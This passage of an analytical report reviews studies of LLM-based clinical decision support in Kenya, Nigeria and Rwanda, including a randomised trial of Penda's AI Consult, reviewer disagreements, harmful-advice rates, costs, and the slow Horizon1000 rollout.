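| Risk of long-term harm | 8.6% | −0.9 | No |

The two clear improvements are small, and tests that the physicians thought useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. The study was large enough to detect a bigger benefit. For errors of any kind, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2. Penda's study found falls of 5.5 points in diagnostic errors and 7.2 in treatment errors, but it used a different scale and Penda also coached its staff.

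The laboratory results do not depend on the physicians' opinions. In the next table, a needless test is one the worker ordered for a patient who turned out not to have the condition, and a missed case is a patient who tested positive but whom the worker had not planned to test. Both are given as shares of all eligible patients.

| Condition | Patients who had it | Needless tests, before and after | Missed cases, before and after |
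|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 2.6% | 52.2%, 48.3% | 0.3%, 0.5% |
| Urinary tract infection | 4.2% | 7.1%, 10.7% | 3.7%, 3.4% |
| Anaemia | 10.9% | 8.2%, 13.4% | 10.0%, 9.8% |

The LLM's advice against malaria tests was appropriate, since the study fell in the dry season and few patients had the disease. But it led workers to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and only one of each was positive. In one visit, the LLM advised confirming malaria with a test before giving medicine, but the worker removed the test and kept the medicine. The patient had malaria. The LLM's comments did not significantly change how often workers planned the wrong treatment for the three conditions.

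The physicians were not a perfect standard either. They had planned to test only four of 49 patients with anaemia, the same number as the workers had before reading the LLM's comments. A plan that moved away from the physician's was therefore not always worse. This is a reason to give weight to the laboratory results, which did not favour the LLM either.

### Why reviewers of the records disagreed

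Abaluck and colleagues also asked three academic doctors in Kano to review the records of 59 patients they had not met. They found errors in 63% of the workers' first plans and 16 percentage points fewer in the revised ones. The physicians who had examined the same patients recorded a fall of less than 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers had picked patients with large expected harms or large changes, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to ordinary visits. Comparing the two groups of doctors is still informative because they judged the same plans.

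Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The LLM often advised workers to treat it, even though its instructions described high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. In the published sample response, the patient had come in with a painful leg joint, and the first recommendation was to recheck her blood pressure, which was 163/107. The academic doctors valued such advice more than the physicians did.

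The academic doctors could be right, since they had more training and untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke years later. But the physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that someone who came about a sore leg would take tablets for life. No one followed the patients long enough to find out which group was right. The Kano results show that a review of records can find a large benefit where physicians who know the patients find almost none, though this does not prove that Penda's improvements were illusory.

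The study has other limits. The workers knew their plans would not affect anyone, so they may have taken less care. They also faced no pressure from patients who wanted a particular drug. They said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. An LLM might help more with the simpler cases that extension workers usually handle, or in a clinic with no physician nearby.

### Harmful advice in Nairobi

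*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines the original, push-button version of AI Consult. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had requested the fullest advice from GPT-4o. The same research group later ran the randomised trial of the newer version.

Before the LLM gave any advice, the physicians had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' notes, most often because of an unsuitable medicine. They thought the advice was generally good. It fitted local guidelines in 99% of cases and contained invented or inaccurate statements in 3.4%. Some of these errors came from local abbreviations, such as when the model took "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision instead of "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although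 that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

In 115 responses (7.8%), the physicians found a recommendation that could harm the patient. They rated 37 of these as major concerns and 78 as minor. Clinicians fully adopted this advice in 25 cases and partly adopted it in 42, together 58% of the 115. A follow-up found no patient who was harmed as a result.

Clinicians were much less likely to act on good advice. The LLM helped remove or reduce a risk in 118 visits, or 22% of the visits where the first note contained a risk. In another 362 visits, it gave helpful guidance but the clinician kept the risky plan. The LLM's harmful advice reached the record in 67 visits, fewer than the 118 where it helped reduce risk, but these totals do not account for how serious the risks were.

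Part of the gap between 58% and 22% can be explained without assuming that clinicians prefer bad advice. Agweyu and colleagues audited the major concerns and found that most were omissions, such as the LLM endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician "adopts" such advice by doing nothing. Following good advice usually requires a change, which takes time and means admitting a mistake. An LLM that approves a poor plan can still do harm by making the clinician more confident in it, but this differs from persuading a careful clinician to do something dangerous.

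The rate of harmful advice is also uncertain. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. Penda had found no harmful answers in its own early check of 100, which would have a chance of less than 1 in 3,000 if the true rate were 7.8%. The two reviews probably used different definitions of harm. If Penda was looking only for major dangers, which the later panel found in 2.5% of responses, finding none in 100 answers would be unsurprising. The safety study also had no comparison group of visits without the tool, and its reviewers judged care from written records.

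### Health workers as a safeguard

Horizon1000's tools are meant to support health workers, not replace them, which assumes that workers can recognise bad advice. The Kano study tested this more directly than the others. The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the LLM's suggestions by whether they would bring a worker's plan closer to the physician's. The LLM made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed about a third of the suggestions. Of those they followed, 58% brought the plan closer, only slightly more than the 53% expected if they had picked at random.

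These workers had about as much training as Kenya's clinical officers. Rwanda's community health workers have much less, and would probably find it harder to spot a wrong dose or an unlikely diagnosis. They may also have more to gain, since a tool could give them knowledge that clinical officers already have. Because relying on them to overrule the software would be weak protection, their tool would need firmer limits than AI Consult's, such as fixed dose tables from national guidelines and automatic referral for danger signs.

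Language could make it harder for health workers to judge AI advice. Of the three studies, only the Rwandan one tested advice in an African language, and it used prepared questions. A worker who receives an oddly phrased answer in Kinyarwanda has to decide whether the wording or the medical advice is wrong, and nobody has yet measured how well workers do that.

AI companies have since replaced the models in these studies with stronger ones. The advice in Rwanda and Nairobi came from models released by early 2025, and even the LLM judges date from 2025. Newer models would probably misread fewer abbreviations and write better Kinyarwanda, and they might choose tests more sensibly. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the physician's description of the symptoms instead of the worker's, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from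 the physician's plan. Missing information was therefore only part of the problem, and a better model could help with the rest. A better model would do less for the Nairobi clinicians who received good advice and left their plans unchanged.

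## The randomised trial in Nairobi, published in June 2026

A randomised trial of AI Consult at Penda's clinics found no clear effect on patients' health. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After statistical adjustment, the estimate suggested a modest benefit instead, but either difference could be due to chance. The trial tested the kind of tool that Horizon1000 promises, but it did not test Horizon1000 itself.

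The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH sponsored it. PATH (2025) announced it in March 2025 and expected results by the end of that year. Penda's clinics enrolled patients from 22 April to 16 July 2025. *Nature Medicine* received the article on 16 December 2025 and published it on 26 June 2026. OpenAI announced Horizon1000 between those dates, on 20 January 2026.

OpenAI had less influence over this trial than over the 2025 error study. According to Agweyu and colleagues, it gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for AI Consult but had no part in designing, analysing or publishing the trial. Two authors, Korom and Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda. At the launch, Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer and a senior author, said he did not yet know whether the tool reduced treatment failures, emergency admissions and deaths, according to GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark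 AI study in Africa*.

### Who took part and what counted as failure

The trial's statistician randomly divided 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics into two groups. In one group, 52 officers used the EMR with AI Consult 2.0, which ran on GPT-4o and checked each visit in the background. The other 51 used the same EMR with the tool switched off.

The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients because clinicians learn from the tool. Suppose a red alert teaches an officer that she has been giving small children too much of a drug. She would then prescribe the right dose to the next child, even if that child were in the group without AI, and the trial would underestimate the tool's benefit. Keeping each officer in one group avoids most of this problem, although officers at the same clinic could still share what they learned.

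Clinicians may have learned from AI Consult before the trial. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used the first version in 47% of visits by September 2024. The 2025 error study ended only four days before the trial began. If officers in the control group had already picked up good habits from the tool, the trial would understate its effect.

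Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. A treatment failure was a return to a clinic with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or a death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events, two to each event, without knowing which group the patient was in.

This measure detects far fewer problems than a review of records. Physicians in the 2025 study found treatment errors in about half of visits, but only about 2% of the trial's patients had a treatment failure. Most of those errors evidently did not lead to anything a patient would report within two weeks. Some, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, would cause harm later, and others may never harm anyone.

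The clinics enrolled 9,691 patients, and the main analysis covered 9,347. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. At a 2% failure rate, the 32 additional patients lost from the AI group would include less than one failure on average, but there could be more if they were hard to reach because they were ill.

The researchers also left out 560 patients who had seen more than one clinical officer, nearly three times the number of treatment failures in the whole trial (196). Some of these patients changed officers only because a shift ended, but others came back for a review, so the exclusions may have removed some treatment failures. Of the 254 patients who saw several officers from the same group, 130 were in the AI group and 124 in the control group, so a large bias from this source is unlikely.

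### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The trial's main result is an odds ratio. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. The odds ratio divides the odds with the tool by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours the tool. From the raw counts,

$$\text{raw odds ratio} = \frac{102 / 4{,}591}{94 / 4{,}560} \approx 1.08$$

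which slightly favours the control group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. (The raw ratio and the upper limit are both 1.08 by coincidence.)

The adjustment accounts for clustering, the tendency of patients who share a clinician or a clinic to have similar results. A careful officer's patients may all do well, and a clinic in a poor neighbourhood may see sicker people. The statistical model therefore estimated a separate baseline risk for each clinic and each officer, and the tool's effect after allowing for those differences.

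This can reverse a result. In a hypothetical example, clinic A has sicker patients than clinic B, and most of clinic A's patients happen to see officers who have the tool.

| Invented example | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 120 of 4,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 128 of 5,000 (2.6%) |

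The tool reduces failures at both clinics, but it looks harmful when their figures are combined, because 80% of the patients in the AI group come from the clinic where failures are common. The odds ratio for failure is 1.6 in the combined data and about 0.75 when patients are compared only with others at the same clinic.

Patients in the real trial were also spread unevenly across the 16 clinics. These are six of the clinics, with the number of patients Agweyu and colleagues analysed at each.

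| Clinic | Patients without AI | Patients with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 1,088 |
| Kawangware | 24 | 329 |
| Mathare North | 92 | 303 |
| Pipeline | 585 | 90 |
| Umoja 1 | 723 | 310 |
| Langata | 221 | 64 |

Randomisation kept the two groups of officers equal in size overall but not at each clinic. If failures were more common at Zimmerman than at Pipeline, for example, the AI group would have a higher raw rate even if the tool helped. The 2025 study avoided this imbalance by giving the tool to half the clinicians at every clinic.

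Differences between officers could have the same effect. If one busy officer in the AI group had many failures, all would count in the raw rate, but the model would attribute some to that officer. The article gives no failure rates by clinic or officer and does not explain the reversal, so the uneven spread is a likely but unproven cause.

The adjusted ratio is the better estimate, because the raw rates compare different mixes of clinics. But it depends heavily on the statistical model. At a 2% failure rate, the 24 control patients at Kawangware would have about 0.5 failures on average, too few for a useful comparison with the AI group at that clinic.

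After the researchers also adjusted for patients' age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the officer's experience, the ratio was 0.72, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.03. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the model that produced them pulls each clinic's result towards the average.

The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

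### The "23% decrease" in news reports

In the AI group, 102 patients had a bad outcome, compared with 94 in a control group of almost the same size. NPR reported that treatment failures had fallen by 23%, but that the decrease was not statistically significant (Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026)). A listener would wrongly conclude that fewer patients in the AI group had a bad outcome.

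The 23% comes from subtracting the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 from 1. It is a statistical model's estimate of how much the tool would lower the odds of failure for patients with similar clinics and clinicians. The confidence interval runs from a 45% decrease in the odds to an 8% increase, so quoting only the 23% gives a false impression of precision. Calling it a decrease in failures confuses the estimated change in odds with a change in the number of failures.

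Other coverage went too far in the opposite direction. Pkhakadze (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care*, treated the trial as a negative result, though one to investigate rather than dismiss. But the trial did not show that there was no benefit, because it could not exclude a 45% reduction. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reported the improvement in clinicians' decisions in its headline and the lack of a clear effect on patients below it. It gave only the raw rates, which on their own do not show the possible benefit.

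The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.5. That ratio lies outside the confidence interval, so AI Consult very probably does not halve short-term treatment failures at Penda.

### How large a conclusive trial would have to be

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For an outcome that affects a share $p_1$ of patients without the tool and $p_2$ with it, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

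$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where 7.84 reflects 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for significance. Because the difference is squared, halving the effect roughly quadruples the size of the trial. The table applies the formula to three reductions. The last is close to the rate of hospitalisation or death in the control group and a reduction of about a quarter.

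| Reduction to detect | Patients in both groups together |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure, from 2% to 1% | 4,600 |
| Treatment failure, from 2% to 1.5% | 21,600 |
| Hospitalisation or death, from 0.37% to 0.28% | 125,000 |

Clustering raises the number of patients needed, because each additional patient adds less information if an officer's patients resemble one another. The trial's planners multiplied by 1.5 to account for this, allowed for losing 10% of patients, and set a target of 9,000. With the same allowances, a trial able to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5% would need about 36,000.

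The trial was too small because Agweyu and colleagues had hoped for a bigger effect. They write that failures were rarer than they had anticipated, which limited the trial's precision, but the failure rate in the control group was 2.0%, matching the 2% their plan had assumed.

The researchers' figure of more than 100,000 patients is the trial size needed to measure effects on hospitalisation and death. After an early safety review, PATH hired two academics, Jishnu Das and Sam Watson, to calculate how large the trial would have to be. The researchers date the result of that calculation to 25 July 2025, nine days after enrolment closed, and they decided not to extend the trial. Mateen gave NPR the figure of 139,000 people while discussing treatment failures, but it fits hospitalisation and death, which are rarer, much better. A trial of treatment failure alone could be much smaller, though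 still about four times the size of this one.

epocrates, a reference service for doctors, suggested that future trials may need to use combined outcomes or measures of the care given. Treatment failure was already a combined outcome, and measures of care leave open whether patients get better. A larger trial would be more convincing, and Horizon1000 could supply the patients. If its 1,000 clinics each received 40 visits a day, they would see 139,000 in less than four days. The difficulty would be the follow-up, since someone has to find out which of those patients went to hospital or died.

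### Better notes but similar prescriptions

The family physicians also graded the records of 2,000 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They rated the AI group higher for diagnoses (odds ratio 1.74), treatment plans (1.71) and completeness of notes (1.68), and all three confidence intervals were well above 1. The physicians used a five-step scale, so 1.74 means that the odds of a higher rating were 74% greater, not that 74% more diagnoses were right.

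Agweyu and colleagues call this strong evidence of better care as well as better records. The result is consistent with the fall in errors at Penda that *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported earlier. But both results rest on written records. In Kano, Abaluck and colleagues found that reviews of such records were more favourable than the judgement of physicians who had examined the patients.

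AI Consult 2.0 adds to the doubt because it helped officers copy parts of its suggestions into the patient's record. A treatment plan could read better because it contained the LLM's wording, whether or not the officer explained the plan to the patient.

The researchers also measured several specific decisions. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) explains that they chose conditions that are common but often untreated or misdiagnosed. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant.

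| Decision | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics for a patient with a fever of 38 °C or more | 135 of 170 (79%) | 110 of 145 (76%) |
| Correct choice about antibiotics for such a patient | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure in an adult | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) |
| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) |
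| Malnutrition diagnosed in an eligible child under five | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) |
| Eligible child referred to a nutritionist | 35 of 120 (29%) | 44 of 130 (34%) |

Most of these groups are small, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Still, if treatment plans had improved as much as the ratings suggest, these results should show some sign of it. The results for antibiotics and blood pressure were slightly worse with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit of giving antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained for on-screen advice to change.

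One other comparison reached statistical significance. Officers with the tool classed fewer adults as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50% against 54%). The researchers think the tool may have moved some patients from "at risk" to "already diabetic", which would be an improvement. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because they tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

### Four cents a visit

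The model cost an average of 4 cents per patient to run. The push-button version cost about half a cent per request, according to the safety study by Agweyu and colleagues, but the new version checks each visit repeatedly. Both amounts are much less than the 20 to 50 cents that the same study gives as an affordable price for a rapid malaria test in poorer countries.

After adjustment, antibiotic costs were 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group (interval 4 to 25 cents), a saving greater than the cost of the model. The University of Birmingham attributed this to more cost-conscious prescribing. In the article, cheaper antibiotics are only one possible explanation, and the larger number of patients in this analysis is another. The researchers chose the comparison after the trial and looked at several types of medicine, so another trial would have to confirm the result.

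The saving, if real, is 11 cents a visit after paying for the model. Penda has roughly 400,000 visits a year, so it would save about $44,000 a year, which would have to cover software engineers, training and support. Penda charges outside researchers up to $500 a month to host a test copy of the system. At $500 a month, a clinic with 1,000 monthly visits would pay an extra 50 cents a visit, although a shared system would cost each clinic much less.

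The saving may also go to someone other than whoever pays for the software. At a private clinic, the patient or an insurer buys the antibiotic, while the clinic pays for the software. A public clinic that supplies free medicine would keep the saving, but it may already stock only the cheapest drugs.

### Visits of eleven minutes

The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. A closer comparison showed that visits with the tool were zero to one minute longer. In the 2025 study, the difference was more than three minutes. Managers in that study were pressing clinicians to respond to alerts, whereas the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so officers in the trial may have spent less time on the advice. The two studies may also have measured visits differently.

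Visits took 11 minutes in both groups. This is much better for waiting patients than the earlier result, but it does not support Gates's hope of making visits twice as fast.

Some time savings may not show up in the length of a visit. Of the clinicians Obong'o and colleagues interviewed about the first version, nine thought it could make visits longer, while 13 said it cut the time they spent seeking second opinions. One said they no longer had to walk from room to room to find a colleague, which also means fewer interruptions for the colleague.

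Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that the larger opportunity is in access to care. An AI that drafted notes for the officer to correct could free up time for more patients. The trial did not test this use of AI. Median patient satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups, and 95% of the patients interviewed thought their visit was the right length.

### Red alerts and how officers responded

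The physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 11 alerts in the worst category. If about a third of visits produce a red alert, as in the 2025 study, roughly 14 in every 1,000 visits would involve unsafe or inappropriate advice.

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2% (232 alerts). The physicians thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases and criticised the other 716 responses. At least 484 of those 716 therefore came from officers who had followed some or all of the advice. Most of the alerts were sound, so the most common fault was probably following the advice only in part.

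This may help explain why better advice did not clearly lead to better health. If an officer adds a missing diagnosis to the record but doesn't change the prescription, the advice has been partly followed, but the patient goes home with the same medicine. Vyonne Njeri, one of Penda's clinical officers, told NPR that the recommendations were helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. She sees five or six patients an hour, which leaves her little time to pick out the useful ones.

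The review covered only red alerts, so it does not show how often the tool gave a green tick to a dangerous plan, which was a weakness in the 2025 study. This false reassurance is harder to notice than bad advice because the officer sees nothing on the screen to question.

### Rare harms

During the trial, 27 patients went to hospital and six died. The physicians did not attribute any of these events to AI Consult. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group were admitted or died. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the results are consistent with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds of admission or death to a near doubling.

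The article's summary calls the tool safe, but its discussion is more careful and warns against treating the lack of a visible difference as proof of equal safety. A common rule of thumb gives an idea of what the trial could have missed. If nobody out of $n$ patients suffers a certain harm, the true rate could still be as high as

$$\frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{4{,}693} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}560}$$

At 400,000 visits a year, one serious harm in every 1,560 visits would mean more than 250 people harmed annually. There was no evidence in the trial of a rate that high, though the calculation assumes that the physicians would have recognised a harm caused by the tool. The possibility of harm on that scale is still a reason for a network that uses such software to keep checking it after the trial.

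No regulator required Penda to do so. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which oversees medical devices, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. In their safety study, Agweyu and colleagues recommend monitoring such tools continuously, as for new drugs, but doubt that companies and clinics will do the extra work unless a regulator demands it. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi who studies AI in health care, told NPR that even approved AI can cause harm, "so oversight has to stay active".

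### Loss of skills

Clinicians who always have a second opinion may stop thinking cases through for themselves. Agweyu and colleagues raise this risk, citing an observational study of specialists who used AI during colonoscopies, but they did not measure the risk in their trial. Obong’o and colleagues did not examine it either, and they note that there is little research on how care changes when a clinic loses such a tool.

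At Penda, however, the decline in first red alerts in 2025 suggested that clinicians were learning, and eight of the people Obong'o and colleagues interviewed said the first version of the tool taught them something. But a clinician can learn from the alerts and still lose practice at judging a difficult case alone.

Researchers could run a simple test by switching the tool off for a random half of its regular users and comparing their decisions with those of officers who had never had it. The result would matter most where connections are unreliable. Even Penda's clinicians complained that the network failed and the system froze, and rural officers who had come to depend on the advice would lose it more often.

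### From private city clinics to rural public ones

Penda is unlike most Kenyan clinics, and the difference could make the trial's result either too pessimistic or too optimistic for Horizon1000.

The tool might do more good elsewhere because Penda's audits and feedback already leave fewer mistakes for software to catch. An officer working alone in a village health centre may make more errors that AI could correct. The trial also left out people who needed emergency care, and most of its patients had infections or fever. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, pointed out that many common illnesses clear up on their own, so even much better decisions may change few outcomes.

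However, Agweyu and colleagues write in the safety study that Penda's supplies, laboratories, electronic records and staff training allowed clinicians to act on the advice. Suppose, as an invented example, that the tool corrects 5 treatment decisions in every 100 at Penda and 10 in every 100 at a rural clinic. If the rural clinic has the right medicine only half the time, 5 patients in every 100 benefit in both places. If the rural clinic keeps its records on paper, the tool cannot read them.

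Staff at a weaker clinic therefore have more room to improve their decisions but are less able to carry them out. The gains are likely to be largest in clinics that have medicines, power and electronic records but little supervision. Rwanda's better-equipped health centres may fit that description, but many of the region's rural clinics do not.

Newer models would probably give better advice than GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for one moment rather than a fixed limit. But GPT-4o's red alerts were already mostly sound, and officers fully followed only a fifth of them. A stronger model would help patients more if the software also made the advice easier to act on during an 11-minute visit.

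The trial provides the least evidence about the groups Horizon1000 may serve first, which Gates named as pregnant women and patients with HIV. It excluded routine antenatal visits, and its 14 days of follow-up are too short to show whether a pregnancy goes well or HIV treatment keeps working.

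## Rollout in Rwanda and larger AI commitments, February to December 2026

By early December 2026, more than ten months after the launch, there was no known public record of a clinic using a Horizon1000 tool. Over the same months, the Gates Foundation increased its other spending on AI. In May it entered a $200 million partnership with Anthropic, and in September it promised at least $1 billion for AI.

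### Progress since the launch

| Measure of progress | Publicly known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clinics reached | No figure found |
| Tools in use and their developers | None found |
| Health workers trained | No figure found |
| Agreements on data or on costs after 2028 | None found |
| Start in Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa | None found; expansion to other countries due "soon" in September |
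| Evaluation of the programme | None found |

Despite these gaps, clinics may be testing tools without publicity, and ministry documents or local news may contain figures that are hard to find.

Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, made the latest statement about the rollout in mid-September. He said the pilot in Rwandan clinics would soon include other African countries, Pollard reported for AP, so work in those countries had probably not begun by then. Pollard also wrote that the $50 million was for training health workers in Rwandan clinics, whereas the launch statements were about AI tools. The partners may have started with training, or Pollard may have used training as shorthand for the whole programme.

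In July the Kigali newspaper *The New Times* listed the foundation's major projects in Rwanda, in an article that allAfrica republished as *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026). Horizon1000 came first. The article described what another project, a syringe factory, was producing, but gave only the January targets for Horizon1000.

Penda needed almost a year to get from the first version of AI Consult to the one that ran in every visit, even though it used its own clinics and software. Horizon1000 has to agree on a tool with a government first, so a slow start is not necessarily a bad sign.

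But the deadline has not moved. If 50 Rwandan clinics were using the tools by early December, roughly the number iAfrica reported in January as the plan, the partners would have to add about 73 clinics a month to reach 1,000 by the start of 2028, or about 38 a month to reach it by the end of that year. At the launch, the corresponding rates were 43 and 29. Rwanda has 510 primary health facilities, according to Furere and colleagues' study of Babyl, so at least 490 of the 1,000 clinics must be in other countries.

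An advantage of the pilot's small size is that it leaves some 460 other facilities in Rwanda for a planned comparison. The foundation's EVAH programme could pay for such a study, though there is no known link between the two programmes. When the Gates Foundation and its partners announced EVAH in February, they argued that checking whether tools are safe and effective helps promising ideas reach wide use sooner. By that argument, Horizon1000 has no reason to wait until the tools have spread before evaluating them.

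In October, Suzman wrote in the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026) that progress requires data systems "that show who is being reached and who is still being left behind". The programme does not yet publicly meet that standard. An easy first step would be to publish a list of clinics, with the date each one started and how often staff use the tool.

### What Gates saw in Rwanda

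Gates visited Rwanda from 20 to 22 July 2026 and met President Paul Kagame on the first day. The president's office said they discussed speeding up collaboration in health, farming, AI and digital public infrastructure, according to allAfrica's *Kagame, Gates Discuss Cooperation in Health, AI, Agriculture* (2026). allAfrica's *Bill Gates in Rwanda to Explore Health, AI Progress* (2026), a *New Times* report on his arrival, again described Horizon1000 in terms of its January plans.

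The same day, the health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana, took Gates to Mwulire, a rural area in Rwamagana District. Gates toured a new health centre that serves more than 37,000 people and has shortened the journey for maternity care and basic consultations. He also met community health workers and learned about the electronic record that the ministry is introducing for them, which should reduce paperwork and supply up-to-date data. allAfrica's *Bill Gates Tours Rwamagana Projects Expanding Access to Healthcare* (2026) describes these stops but does not mention a Horizon1000 tool. Mwulire probably did not have one yet, since the minister would have had good reason to show it to a funder.

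According to the ministry, community health workers in Mwulire carried out up to 65% of malaria screenings and gave up to 82% of malaria treatments over six months. A tool that ran only in the health centre would miss most malaria care.

The figures also suggest that the two groups of staff need help with different problems. If community health workers did 65% of the screening and 82% of the treatment, health facilities did 35% and 18%, and a screening by a community health worker was about two and a half times as likely to lead to malaria treatment as one at a health facility. This estimate is rough because the ministry qualified its figures with "up to". It is consistent with villagers getting malaria treatment near home, while more of the patients screened at health centres have another illness. An LLM might be more useful for those patients.

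In Rwanda's health centres, an adviser like AI Consult would have to work with eBuzima, the electronic record system that the ministry and its partners developed. According to *How Rwanda is delivering better health outcomes with digital tools*, by the global health organisation Resolve to Save Lives, the early version copied the paper process, and health workers had no system to warn them when a patient was getting worse. The organisation then helped redesign the software around what nurses need. The redesign could matter as much to Horizon1000 as the choice of language model, because nurses are more likely to type during the visit if the record is quick to use. In Nairobi, some advice came too late because clinicians typed their notes after the patient had left.

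On 21 July Gates visited the National Health Intelligence Centre in Kigali, which collects data from across the health system. According to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre* (2026), Rwanda's Ministry of Health said its collaboration with the foundation would help the centre anticipate outbreaks and issue early warnings. An Ebola outbreak had begun in the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo in May, and the ministry was publishing prevention notices, which appear among the updates on its page *New Health Intelligence Center to drive real-time, evidence-based decisions*.

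Predicting outbreaks is a different task from advising a nurse, and the *New Times* report did not connect the expansion with Horizon1000. The centre's AI lab could still become important to the programme by testing the tools before clinics receive them, since "validation and evaluation" is one of its four areas of work. But the lab also develops AI tools for medical decisions, so outside researchers should help evaluate any that it helped to build.

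### The argument in Butaro

Gates ended the visit with a speech at the University of Global Health Equity in Butaro, a medical school closely associated with the late Paul Farmer, an American doctor who worked in Haiti and Rwanda. Gates argued that leaving AI to the market would be unjust, drawing on a lesson he credited to Farmer, that inventions do not matter "unless they reach all the people who need them".

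The text of the speech, published as Gates (2026), *Paul E. Farmer Butaro Dialogues on Health Equity and Innovation*, does not name Horizon1000. Gates said that Rwanda was working with his foundation and AI companies "to see how it can benefit the health system", which suggests the programme was still choosing its tools. He left institutions like the university to determine whether speech recognition in the local language is good enough and whether the tools deal with the conditions that matter most in Rwanda. He also said that the developers would have to add knowledge and data found only in Rwanda to the system, but did not say who would control those data.

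Gates was much more certain about the benefits, saying tools that help health workers make decisions and save time "will save many, many lives". He did not mention that the Nairobi trial his foundation funded had reported no clear effect on patients' health less than four weeks earlier. The trial does not rule out a useful benefit, so he may turn out to be right, but its results do not justify such certainty.

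He cited vaccines as one example of what reaching everyone can achieve, crediting those against pneumococcus and rotavirus, and a combined vaccine against five diseases, with part of the worldwide fall in child deaths. The comparison only partly supports his case. When a country gets a proven vaccine ten years late, children die whom it would have saved, but nobody yet knows how many people die because a clinic lacks an AI adviser, or whether any do. His argument therefore justifies testing AI in African clinics as early as anywhere else, but gives weaker support for installing AI in 1,000 of them by a fixed date.

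Rwanda's progress in reducing child deaths makes careful testing of the AI tools more important. Gates said on his arrival that deaths among children under five had fallen from 59,000 in 2000 to 16,000, a drop of 73%. In Butaro he said the drop was 80%, probably because he was using the death rate, which falls faster than the number of deaths when the population grows. Rwanda achieved nearly all of this without language models, so if child deaths keep falling after clinics receive AI tools, the trend alone will not show that the tools helped.

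### The Anthropic partnership

In May 2026 the foundation and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, announced a four-year, $200 million partnership. It covers health, education and what the partners call economic mobility, which includes farming. The largest part is to go to health in low- and middle-income countries, according to a Quartz article that Currier quotes on a copyright blog.

The foundation provides grants, programme design and expertise, while Anthropic provides usage credits for its Claude models and support from its technical staff. It is unclear how much of the $200 million each side contributes, so, as with Horizon1000, it is also unclear how much could go to training and equipment.

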